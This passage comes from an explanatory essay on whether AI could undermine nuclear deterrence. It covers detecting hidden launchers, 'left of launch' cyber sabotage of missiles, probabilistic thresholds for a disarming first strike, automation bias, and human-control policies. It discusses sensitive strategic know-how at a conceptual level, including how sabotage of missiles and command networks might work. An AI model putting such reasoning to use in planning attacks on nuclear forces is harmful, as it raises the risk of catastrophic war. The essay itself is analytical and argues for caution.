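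The attacker can test its detection software in peacetime. Suppose agents on the ground independently report the positions of 20 launchers, and the software has already found all 20. By the formula for test records, that supports a detection rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. To support a rate of 99.95%, the attacker would need nearly 6,000 such reports without a miss by the software. The agents might also overlook the same well-hidden launchers as the software, which would make the detection rate look higher than it is.

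Even a perfect score in peacetime would not show that the software could find every launcher in a war, because the defender may be saving some countermeasures until then. Checking the number of launchers found against an intelligence estimate adds little evidence. If the estimate is 100 and the software finds 100, ten of those may be decoys while ten real launchers are hidden in tunnels.

### Can research outrun concealment?

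Optimists about counterforce answer that the attacker could adapt before the war. pimpale imagines a country in the 2030s whose lead in AI lets it design sensors, satellites and software much faster than its rival. The attacker would overcome each countermeasure before the defender could find another. On this view, a country with a large enough lead could develop the capability for a disarming strike within two to five years. Submarines take so long to redesign that new sensors might make them detectable for a time, whatever their owners did.

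Cold War history partly supports this argument. Experts repeatedly called targets impossible to find, and American intelligence then found many of them. Since 1991 the United States has gained stealthy drones that can loiter over launchers, ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, and systems that combine intercepted signals within moments. Fetter and Sankaran's doubts about machine learning rest partly on a 2020 study's claim that continued progress in the field was economically unsustainable. Progress since then has been much faster than that claim implied.

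Many countermeasures need little research. Driving launchers at 60 km/h instead of 40 more than doubles the area they could reach in half an hour, from about 1,250 to 2,800 square kilometres. Defenders can also use netting and tunnels without matching the attacker's AI. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, adds that a defender could attack satellites in a crisis and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. The attacker has to manufacture and deploy its new sensors, which pimpale admits may be harder to speed up than designing them. A large deployment would also warn the defender.

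Faster research helps most against countermeasures that the attacker has seen. It could also help against those the attacker can imagine, since an AI system might generate thousands of possible disguises and train a detector to recognize launchers or submarines despite them. But even if the detector succeeded against every disguise it was trained on, that would not show that the enemy's actual disguise was one of them.

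The attacker might avoid having to search for launchers on land by striking while they are still in their garrisons, as in Lieber and Press's model. It would then need to find only the few submarines at sea. If satellites detected crews preparing to leave during a crisis, the attacker would have a reason to strike within hours. Software would have to distinguish a wartime dispersal from an exercise, and an attacker that waited for a second assessment could lose its chance to hit the launchers in their garrisons.

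## Stopping missiles before launch

An attacker that cannot find or hit every launcher might try to stop the missiles from firing. American officials call this "left of launch" because it comes before the launch on a timeline drawn from left to right. Grego (2015), in *A Tough Week for Missile Defense Advocates*, extends the term to persuading a country not to build missiles. It usually means something more forceful, such as corrupting a missile's software, jamming its signals, planting faulty parts in its supply chain, cutting the network that carries the launch order, or bombing the launcher. Bombing is the oldest of these methods, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the Allies destroyed German V-1 flying bombs on their launchers in the Second World War.

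### From the 2014 memo to Golden Dome

On 5 November 2014 the heads of the US Navy and Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Raymond Odierno, wrote to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel that the country's missile-defence strategy was "unsustainable". Officers in the staff talks that led to the memo had complained that shooting down one rocket with another would always cost the defender more than the attacker. The chiefs wanted a cheaper approach that included "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense", meaning methods that do not physically hit the missile. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Pentagon plans hard look at missile* (2015), Hagel said a Pentagon review had found the existing policy sound.

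The memo was a request and doesn't show that a weapon existed. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, describes the strategy as pre-emptive attack using electronic means and force, but the chiefs used a milder phrase.

The idea behind "left of launch" was public before the memo, although The New Republic suggests that the memo was the first public use of the term. *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), a New York Times investigation carried by the Anchorage Daily News, reports that General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced in 2013 that "cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack" would supplement interceptors.

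Official policy has since become more explicit. In 2019 the first Trump administration's missile-defence review made attacks on enemy missiles part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and protective measures such as hardening. Grego, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called this "a kinetic version of left of launch". In January 2025 President Trump's order *The Iron Dome for America* required the Pentagon to plan a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, including weapons that defeat missile attacks "prior to launch".

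It is unclear how much of this the Pentagon is building. General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, told the Washington Examiner that "left of launch counterattacks" would be a core component, according to The New Republic. But his *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), written for a Senate subcommittee, doesn't mention them. ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* reports that in October 2026 an officer of the task force preparing to operate Golden Dome said its cyber work was purely defensive. These statements could all be true if another command carried out the attacks. Outsiders have little chance of checking, since even the Congressional Budget Office could not get a briefing on the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026).

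### North Korea's failed launches

The best-documented use of these methods is against North Korean missile tests. The Times investigation, based on interviews with officials and public records, found that in early 2014 President Obama ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the tests. He had concluded that traditional missile defences could not protect the continental United States. The Bush administration had already stepped up efforts to slip defective parts into North Korea's supply chain.

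North Korean missiles then began to explode or veer off course. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed in 88% of its flight tests. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* contrasts this with a 13% failure rate for Russians using the same type of missile.

That comparison is weaker evidence of sabotage than it looks. Seven failures in eight launches would give a failure rate of 88%. A missile that normally fails 13% of the time would do that badly in only about four of every million sets of eight launches, so the Musudan was clearly much less reliable than the Russian missile. But a new, badly made missile that fails 75% of the time without any sabotage would do as badly in more than a third of such sets. The failure rate alone doesn't show whether the cause was American interference or poor engineering, and both may have contributed.

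Supporters of the programme told the Times that it had delayed by several years a North Korean missile able to reach American cities. North Korea first flew an intercontinental missile in July 2017, four months after the article appeared. The New Republic calls the tactic effective, but the Times concluded that the United States still could not effectively counter the North's missile programme.

Spoiling tests is also easier than stopping an attack. A saboteur can try again at the next test, and each failed test delays the other side. The United States and Israel had the same advantage when they used the Stuxnet worm against an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. The worm repeatedly damaged a fixed target for several years until the Iranians discovered it and recovered. To stop a nuclear attack, sabotage would have to work at the right moment on many missiles at different sites.

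### AI in the 2026 reporting

The New Republic argued in 2026 that AI is entering left-of-launch work. Part of its evidence is that the AI company Rhombus Power has a $200 million Air Force contract for software that supports strategic decisions, and that it reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. Neither fact shows that the company's software helps anyone attack missiles. Job advertisements for AI engineers at STRATCOM and for an AI adviser on Tomahawk cruise missiles are even weaker evidence, because the people hired could work on many things.

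The clearest public document on prediction is the Defense Innovation Unit's request for software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should uncover "predictive threat behaviors" and show results within five seconds of receiving data. Its alerts should include confidence scores and go to analysts or directly into automated systems. The stated purpose is to understand space and missile threats. The published description does not mention attacking missiles before launch, though such alerts could help someone decide to do so.

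AI might also help with the cyber attack itself. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this was the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess, because defenders will use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses.

### No test on the real target

The Air Force can test-fire a missile without making an enemy silo any harder to destroy. But testing a cyber attack on the real network may reveal it, and the target's engineers can then fix the weakness it exploits. Winter-Levy adds that a test against a nuclear command network might look like the start of a disarming strike.

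The attacker has to practise on a copy of the network, built from whatever it knows about some of the most secret and best-protected systems in the world. Repeated success would show that the attack works against the copy, but not that the copy matches the real network.

The real network also changes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the target updates or replaces the component the attack depends on. The attack has a 54% chance of still being usable after a year and a 29% chance after two, even if the target never suspects anything. The attacker can stay inside the network to watch for changes, but the longer it stays, the more likely somebody is to find it.

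A launcher disabled by the attack looks exactly the same from outside as a working launcher whose crew has not received an order. The attacker may not learn whether the attack worked until the crew tries to launch, and if the missile flies, there is no time to repair the attack and try again. Signals from inside the network could confirm success earlier, but a defender who had discovered the intrusion could fake them.

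Planners are attracted by the chance to create a shared fault in the enemy's force. If 100 launchers run the same program, one flaw might disable all of them, including launchers the attacker has never located. But if that one attack failed, all 100 could still fire. States also avoid depending on one system. Nikita Lalwani, speaking on the same podcast, said that the American command network has more than 150 component systems. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which an attack on communications cannot delete. The commander opens the letter after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and it may tell the commander to retaliate.

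### One correct alarm in a hundred

Stopping a missile before launch means acting on a prediction that it will be launched. Satellites can detect a missile in flight, but the signs of a coming launch, such as crews leaving their garrison or a burst of radio traffic, also appear in exercises.

Suppose a country makes real launch preparations on one day in 10,000, and a prediction system catches 99% of them but gives a false alarm on 1% of other days. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the system would probably catch the one real case and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, even though the system seems to be 99% accurate.

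Intelligence from a crisis can raise that figure a great deal, just as tension makes a warning of missiles in flight more believable:

| Chance of real preparations that day | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

The 92% in the last row, which looks high enough to act on, assumes that the system still gives false alarms on only 1% of days. In a crisis, the other side may disperse its launchers and put its crews on alert as a precaution. If this raises false alarms to 10% of days, the 92% falls to 52%. Analysts could also count the same evidence twice. If they put the chance at one in ten because of an intercepted message, and the software also used that message to produce its alarm, the alarm should raise their estimate by less than the table shows.

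Real preparations don't always end in a launch either. A government may ready its missiles to deter an attack or to be able to retaliate. If only one in five preparations would lead to a launch, a 92% chance that a government is preparing its missiles means only an 18% chance that it would launch them.

Nobody could confirm the system's 99% detection rate from experience. That would require observing 299 real launch preparations without a miss, which would take more than 8,000 years if one occurred every 10,000 days. Developers would have to rely on simulations too, and the intelligence behind those simulations may be wrong, a weakness that Falcone and colleagues see in early-warning software. North Korea's missile tests provide some real examples of preparations, but its crews might prepare differently for a war.

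All this can be hard to see from an overall accuracy figure. The New Republic reports that a Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and that 25,000 of them (78%) were correct. In the example above, a program that predicted "no preparations" every day would be right 99.99% of the time but would never give a warning. A buyer needs to know how many real events the software missed and how many of its alarms were false.

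A crisis makes an alarm more believable, but it also makes acting on a false alarm more dangerous. Outside a crisis, a government that found its missile computers failing might blame its own engineers. During a crisis, it would already be watching for signs of an attack and might conclude that an attack had begun. If 92% of alarms were correct, about one in twelve would lead to interference with a country that was not preparing to launch.

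Software can also give reasons for restraint. Rhombus says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it might have seemed. This is the company's own account, but it suggests a safer use for uncertain predictions, as a guide to where to look more closely.

### Buying time

Supporters argue that left-of-launch attacks are better than the alternatives. A President who believes that North Korea is about to fire could wait and rely on interceptors, which had failed in 56% of their flight tests at the time of the Times report. He could also bomb the launch sites, but he would have little chance of hitting them all and would perhaps start the war he wanted to avoid. Disabling the missiles might prevent a nuclear strike without killing anyone. Lawfare notes that Ash Carter, Obama's last defence secretary, had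 long advocated pre-emptive strikes on North Korean missiles, and a cyber attack looks restrained by comparison.

Sabotage would not have to be perfect to help. If ten missiles are coming and the defence has an 80% chance of stopping each one, it has about an 11% chance of stopping all ten. If sabotage keeps five of them on the ground, the chance of stopping all the others rises to 33%. This is a good argument for damage limitation against a small arsenal, provided the President doesn't take bigger risks because he expects the sabotage to work.

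The sabotage might also gain time for diplomats to settle the crisis, but Winter-Levy's example of how a delay might be used is hunting the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers. In Blair's timetable, American silos begin firing 22 minutes after a Russian launch. If interference with communications held them up by ten minutes, Russian warheads could arrive first. The target country might not be able to tell an attack meant to delay a launch from one meant to clear the way for a disarming strike.

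### Seen from the target's side

Critics worry most that a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy, to block one launch or to prevent all retaliation. Lalwani lists cutting communications as one way to defeat a second-strike capability, so the government could reasonably assume the worst. A World Economic Forum article (2019) warns that a country in this position may feel it has to use its missiles or lose them.

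The belief that such attacks are possible could have this effect even if no attack takes place. Officials who have read about left-of-launch weapons may mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage. In June 1980, a faulty chip sent false attack data to American command posts. If a similar part failed today during a confrontation with a rival known to want such weapons, officers might first suspect the rival of sabotage.

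The side that has the weapon must reveal something about it to deter anyone, but every detail helps the target find the weakness the weapon exploits. The Times withheld some of what it knew to keep North Korea from learning how to defeat the attacks. A vague threat is safer to make, but it may be a bluff, and according to the World Economic Forum article, an attacker could also deceive itself about what its cyber weapon can do.

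The Times reported experts' warnings that Russia and China might feel free to follow the American example and target American missiles. Some strategists want to put all nuclear systems off limits to cyber attack. Amy Zegart, a Stanford intelligence specialist, told the Times that she understood the urgency but that in 30 years Americans might look back on such attacks as very dangerous. Russia and China have jointly condemned Golden Dome, partly for its plans to attack missiles before launch.

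The case for interference is stronger against North Korea than against Russia or China. North Korea has fewer missiles, so stopping some of them could greatly reduce the number that reach the United States. Against Russia, even a successful cyber attack would probably leave submarines able to retaliate, and the Russian government would have more reason to see it as the start of a larger strike. A government that feared such an attack could also authorise local commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital. Cutting its communications might then cause a launch.

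## How much confidence would be enough

Every method of attacking nuclear forces leaves some chance that enemy weapons survive, so a leader considering such an attack would need to decide how small that chance had to be. Some writers ask for near-certainty. Others would accept worse odds if waiting looked more dangerous, or ask only that a machine make fewer mistakes than people would. One can also argue that no such probability should ever count as grounds for using nuclear weapons.

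### Near-certainty

A strike described as "95% effective" might always destroy 95% of the enemy's warheads, leaving 15 out of 300. Or it might have a 95% chance of destroying them all and a 5% chance of leaving some, perhaps a great many.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a written summary of an interview with the two analysts, considers the share of an arsenal that an attack would destroy. It concludes that if 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could still do vast damage to the United States, so most leaders would not attack without complete certainty. In the interview itself, Winter-Levy gave the example of destroying 90% and said the dominant view among academics is that this would not be a meaningful victory.

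Lalwani doubted that any leader could verify a claim of certainty. She asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the President that an AI system knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To believe it, he would have to be certain that the system had overcome every countermeasure, including any China had designed with its own AI. Nobody could test the whole strike first. Winter-Levy added that the President would be firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

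They also point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly for ethical and political reasons. This is weak evidence about a disarming strike, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy and American leaders did not expect a nuclear attack within the hour.

The best objection to requiring near-certainty is that it assumes the alternative to a strike is peace. But a leader who expects the enemy to fire anyway has to compare the strike with being attacked. Supporters of damage limitation see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and Winter-Levy acknowledged that their approach has long been American policy. He thought that how much damage a country would accept was a political question that technology could not settle.

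### When waiting looks worse

This comparison depends on three quantities, if we count only the attacker's own losses and set the harm from a full enemy attack at 1. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy attacks if the leader waits, *s* the harm from retaliation after a strike that works as planned, and *f* the chance that the strike fails entirely, in which case the enemy retaliates with everything it has.

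Waiting then costs *p* on average. Striking costs *s* if it works and 1 if it fails, or (1 − *f*)*s* + *f* on average. Striking seems better only if

*p* > (1 − *f*)*s* + *f*.

The table gives the chance of enemy attack above which striking seems better.

| Chance that the strike fails entirely | Survivors do 5% of the harm | Survivors do 20% | Survivors do 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
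| 2% | 7% | 22% | 61% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 28% | 64% |
| 30% | 33.5% | 44% | 72% |

With a 10% chance of failure and little harm from the surviving weapons, a strike would be justified if the leader thought an enemy attack was at least 14.5% likely. In an earlier example, an alarm with a 92% chance of being right about launch preparations meant only about an 18% chance of an actual launch. By this formula the leader should strike on that alarm, even though the enemy would not have attacked about four times out of five.

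The low bar is based on 5% of the warheads doing 5% of the harm. But an enemy with few warheads left could aim them at the largest cities, while the additional warheads in a larger attack would fall on smaller places or on places already in ruins. If the few surviving warheads did 60% of the harm, the bar would rise from 14.5% to 64%, even if the strike worked just as well. Much of the dispute between damage limitation and near-certainty is about this share of the harm, which weapons tests can't determine.

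Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a strike need not be perfect if missile defences can stop the missiles it misses. Pimpale's longer blog post on the subject calls current American defences grossly inadequate for this, as they have 44 interceptors that each hit about 55% of the time. Firing four at each of 11 warheads would give a 63% chance of stopping them all, if failures were independent and the enemy used no decoys. Against the 200 warheads that one submarine might carry, the same 44 interceptors would stop about 24.

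Pimpale expects AI to make interceptors much cheaper by automating design, testing paperwork and other office work. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence could afford to outbuild the attacker. The blog post describes a hypothetical defence with about 100,000 interceptors in space.

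Winter-Levy is more sceptical. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States was considering a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Decoys would remain cheap, and rivals would have years to respond while the United States built the system. Even a much better defence would do little if the strike failed entirely, because interceptors that could stop 15 warheads would not stop several hundred. With a 10% chance of total failure, the bar therefore could not fall much below 10%.

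The formula also depends on the period over which the leader estimates the chance of attack. If an enemy has a 1% chance of attacking each year, it has about a 40% chance of attacking at some point in the next 50 years. The formula could then justify a strike outside any crisis, against a country that would probably never have attacked. It gives no value to the leader's ability to wait an hour or a year and decide again with better information, which is lost once the leader fires.

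Above all, it leaves out the people attacked. Pimpale writes that planners expected even a perfect Cold War counterforce strike to kill tens of millions of people through fallout. He thinks very accurate, low-yield weapons might reduce the toll to tens of thousands. Suppose the attacker counts those deaths on the same scale as its own and puts them at 0.3. The bar then rises from 14.5% to 44.5%, or from 64% to 94%. In the latter case, if the strike's victims counted for more than 0.36, no chance of enemy attack would be high enough. (This ignores the people whom retaliation would kill if the enemy attacked first.)

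This second answer also leaves out fallout and climate effects in other countries, the law, and the consequences of breaking an 80-year habit of not using nuclear weapons. The best objection, though, is that it requires three numbers nobody knows, so leaders can find plausible values to support either striking or waiting, whichever they already want.

### Better than tired people

Another approach is to compare a machine with the people who would otherwise do the job. Tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, so software could make errors and still be an improvement. Horowitz, citing the legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen, reports this argument as one side of the debate about AI and stability.

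Comparing a program with human officers is fair for some tasks. A program that counts missile tracks doesn't have to be perfect to do better than an exhausted officer at four in the morning. But the record of human performance is hard to use as a benchmark. Officers correctly rejected the warnings of November 1979, of 3 and 6 June 1980, and of September 1983. By the formula for test records, four successes out of four support a reliability of at least 47%, with 95% confidence. Adding the 147 routine conferences of 1979 and early 1980 would raise that to 98%, although many of those signals were probably easy to reject. There is also no record of how well people recognise a real nuclear attack.

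Software should also be compared with a group of people. Suppose three officers must each accept a warning before it goes further, and each would accept 10% of false warnings. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a false warning 0.1% of the time. Software that accepted 1% of false warnings would therefore make this error a tenth as often as one officer, but ten times as often as the three together. Real officers share screens and defer to superiors, so their errors are not fully independent, but replacing them with a single program would remove whatever independence they have.

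Keeping the officers and giving them the software may not combine the strengths of both. Horowitz cites experiments in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor a system. People without an automated aid did better than people with one that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

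Outperforming human analysts is too low a standard for software used to plan a disarming strike. If analysts could find each of ten submarines 60% of the time, they would find all ten less than 1% of the time. Software that found each one 90% of the time would do much better than the analysts, but it would still miss at least one submarine in about two attempts out of three. If nobody trusts the analysts enough to attack, the alternative to a strike planned by software is not attacking at all.

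### No probability as permission

The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research centre, describes a senior official who learns from an AI system that a launch is 94% probable. The system is a deep-learning model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, so the official has only that number to go on. Petrov had a reason to doubt the Soviet satellites because he knew how they worked and how they might fail.

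No one can check an estimated 94% chance of nuclear attack against a record of real attacks, the way a weather forecaster can check forecasts of a 94% chance of rain against a few hundred days of weather. Two careful teams could train programs on different simulations and get 94% and 40% from the same sensor data, and no one could tell which was closer. Each figure would mostly depend on what the team had assumed about the enemy.

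On this view, a leader should never treat such a figure, however high, as authority to use nuclear weapons. Lin comes close to this view. He calls it absurd to use AI for the launch decision itself, and he considers AI poorly suited to judging an enemy's intentions because there is no clear truth to check its answers against. He also wants people who fear nuclear war to make the decision, because it should involve wisdom, compassion and mercy.

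The best objection is that a leader who rejects the confidence estimate still has to act on an untested belief. A leader who waits is assuming that the enemy probably won't fire, or that enough of the leader's own weapons will survive if it does. Nuclear deterrence as a whole also rests on untested judgements.

But a country with submarines safely at sea can still retaliate if it wrongly decides to wait, whereas a mistaken first strike starts the war. Countries with a secure second-strike capability can therefore follow the rule most easily. A small nuclear state that expects to lose all its weapons in the first half-hour would risk much more by following it. For a first strike by the United States, the refusal seems the soundest of the four answers, because the strike's success depends on the quantities that are hardest to test and the country has another way to deter an attack.

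### Overconfidence, then distrust

All of these standards depend on what people believe about the software. A leader who badly overrates a system can be certain it will work, and so can meet even a standard of near-certainty.

Horowitz's prediction that people will first overrate AI and later underrate it comes from a three-period model of new technologies. In the first period, people expect more from a technology than it can do. In the second, they lose trust after disappointments or accidents, even though the technology keeps improving, and they reject help they should accept. In the third, experience brings their beliefs closer to the technology's actual performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

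His example of excessive distrust is the Union Army in the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature by the start of the war, but leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loaders, and the delay in switching probably hurt the army's performance. Similarly, in surveys nearly a decade ago, soldiers preferred air support from aircraft with pilots aboard to support from drones with identical capabilities.

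Horowitz calls his model notional, and not every technology follows it. DVD players, for example, improved steadily and expectations rose with them. In research with Lauren Kahn, he also found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to trust it too much. He recommends training, and suggests that trusting a good missile-warning program slightly too little could help guard against automation bias.

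Overconfidence would greatly affect the strike-or-wait calculation. Suppose a leader believes that a strike has a 2% chance of failing entirely when the true figure is 30%, and that survivors would do 5% of the harm. He would think that a 7% chance of enemy attack justified striking, but with the true figure the formula gives a threshold of 33.5%. If he put the chance of attack at 20%, he would strike when the formula favored waiting.

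Too much distrust is also dangerous. A program might correctly identify a false warning and give officers several more minutes to confirm that it is false. If they had stopped believing the program after earlier errors, they would waste those minutes.

Operators need experience to calibrate their trust in software, and they get no experience of a disarming strike before the first one. Warning software is a little easier to judge because it runs every day and its operators can count its false alarms, although they cannot count the real attacks it would miss. Users of software for guiding a first strike could stay in the period of overconfidence for decades without anyone noticing. They might even trust the software more each year because AI was doing well at other work.

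### What the defender can see

Suppose the attacker is well calibrated and privately gives its new strike system a 60% chance of success. It would never attack at those odds. The defender cannot see that estimate and would have little reason to believe it if the attacker announced it. The defender does see satellites, accurate missiles and underwater drones, and it knows that a software update could improve them overnight. Like the cautious defender Bunn and Tsipis described in 1983, it will probably plan as if the system will work.

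Even if the defender learned the true figure, 60% would be alarming. It would mean a better-than-even chance of losing its ability to retaliate.

Some of the capability might be invisible to other countries. Winter-Levy noted that outsiders would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean, but not a breakthrough in processing intelligence that a country already collects. A hidden breakthrough could give the attacker an advantage until the other side responded. Because such breakthroughs are hard to see, a nervous defender could also respond to one that had not happened.

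Pimpale writes that governments that believed AI was weakening their deterrent could build more weapons, allow less time for decisions, rely more on launching at the first warning, and attack their rivals' satellites or chip factories. Winter-Levy adds that they could drive mobile launchers faster, cut radio traffic and give lower-ranking officers authority to fire. Each step helps preserve the ability to retaliate, but some also make an accident more likely. If these steps add a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a mistaken launch, a country with a counterforce system it never meant to use still faces an added risk of about 2% over 20 years.

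In a crisis the effect can reinforce itself, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A leader might first put the chance of enemy attack at 5%, well below the 14.5% threshold in the earlier example. The enemy, fearing a disarming strike, disperses its launchers and gives local commanders permission to fire. The leader now puts the chance at 20%, and the formula favours striking. The leader's own weapons prompted the defensive measures that raised the estimate.

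Pimpale considers a country that displays its new capability openly, hoping to frighten a weaker rival into giving in without a fight. That could work even if the country didn't trust its own system, as long as the rival did. But the display would also give the rival time and a reason to take all the precautions above.

Horowitz expects countries that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with AI, and he suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be especially tempted to automate. He thinks autocrats have a further motive, because software would leave fewer soldiers who could disobey an order to fire.

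### Rules in writing, with and without numbers

The United States has numerical standards for nuclear weapons, but they cover accidental detonation. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the chance that a faulty warhead would explode by itself. The chance must be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. With 4,000 warheads, the limit for normal conditions allows about a four-in-a-million chance that any of them ever detonates by itself.

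Engineers rely on physical design to support such figures, because they could not test billions of warheads. Barriers keep electricity from the detonators unless a distinctive signal arrives, and a part the weapon needs to detonate is built to fail in a fire before the barriers do. Laboratories can test how each part behaves when heated. Strike software has no equivalent part that reliably fails first. The limits also would not apply to a warhead that exploded as ordered because a program had misread its data.

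The official rules on AI contain no numbers.

| Rule | What it covers | Numerical limit? | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warhead safety limits, 1968 | Unintended detonation | Yes | No publicly known change |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision | No | A general repeated it to the Senate in 2025 |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No agreed definition or means of checking |
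| US defence law for 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, communications, and carrying out a decision | No | A statement of policy without a technical test |

In the 2022 review, the Biden administration promised human involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a President's decisions on nuclear use. A new administration can replace its predecessor's review, but General Cotton used nearly the same words in March 2025. Lin says it is unclear whether "the loop" in such promises includes judging early-warning data or recommending targets. The word "informing" suggests that the American promise includes both, but the policy doesn't identify the critical actions.

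Lin also describes how a system could satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose. Software could do everything from processing satellite data to making a high-confidence recommendation, leaving the national leader as the only human in the chain. The leader would be in the loop but would know only what the software had reported. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least make people ask what the human is supposed to do.

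In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is narrower than the American promise because it doesn't cover the information behind the decision. France and Britain have made their own commitments. Horowitz's list of nuclear powers that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions does not include Russia.

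The defence authorisation act for 2025 includes Congress's policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards, among them the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision. Like the agreement with China, the statement does not clearly cover the software that advises the President. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred spending on any autonomous nuclear launch without meaningful human control, but it did not become law in that Congress. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, judges that legislation and diplomacy are both failing to keep pace with the technology.

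Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or a way to hold one another to it. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* likewise finds that no major power has agreed on what meaningful human control requires in practice. It adds that a Biden-era declaration on responsible military AI remains in place but seems to receive little attention.

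Kimball urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on AI in nuclear systems at their September 2026 summit. Axios reported that the summit produced an AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. The two governments could use these to negotiate nuclear rules, but Lin doubts that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear forces could be verified. Satellites can count silos, but to check limits on AI, an inspector would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and the computer's owner could disguise the code's purpose.

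He puts more faith in restraint by each country over its own systems. He lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky, and applying them to three possible uses gives roughly these results:

| Lin's condition | Predicting which missile parts will wear out | Checking a list of silos before a war | Finding mobile launchers during a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Mostly | No | No |
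| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |
| Someone can check it against the truth | Yes | Mostly | Rarely before impact |
| The job can continue without AI | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| People can prevent the worst outcome | Yes | Yes, until launch | No |

Lin warns against adding up the conditions on a single scale, because they measure different things. He suggests only that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets. This test is less precise than a figure like one in a billion, but it separates the uses clearly, and an official could apply it without needing a probability that no one can know.

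None of these public rules gives a numerical limit for software that warns of an attack, picks nuclear targets or estimates whether a strike would succeed. The secret rules for certifying the nuclear command system may contain one. A government could easily write one by borrowing the warhead limit and requiring that software mistake no more than one in a million false alarms for an attack. To show with 95% confidence that the software met this limit, engineers would have to test it on about three million realistic false alarms without an error. Only a simulation could supply that many, so the result would depend on the simulation's assumptions.

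Requirements that someone can inspect would probably do more good than a required level of confidence. Kimball wants militaries to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. He also wants "firebreaks" in command systems to block automated steps towards escalation, and forces that don't depend on a prompt counterattack. An auditor could check whether crews still see the raw sensor data or whether a second program uses different code, but couldn't verify a claim that a disarming strike has a 99% chance of success.
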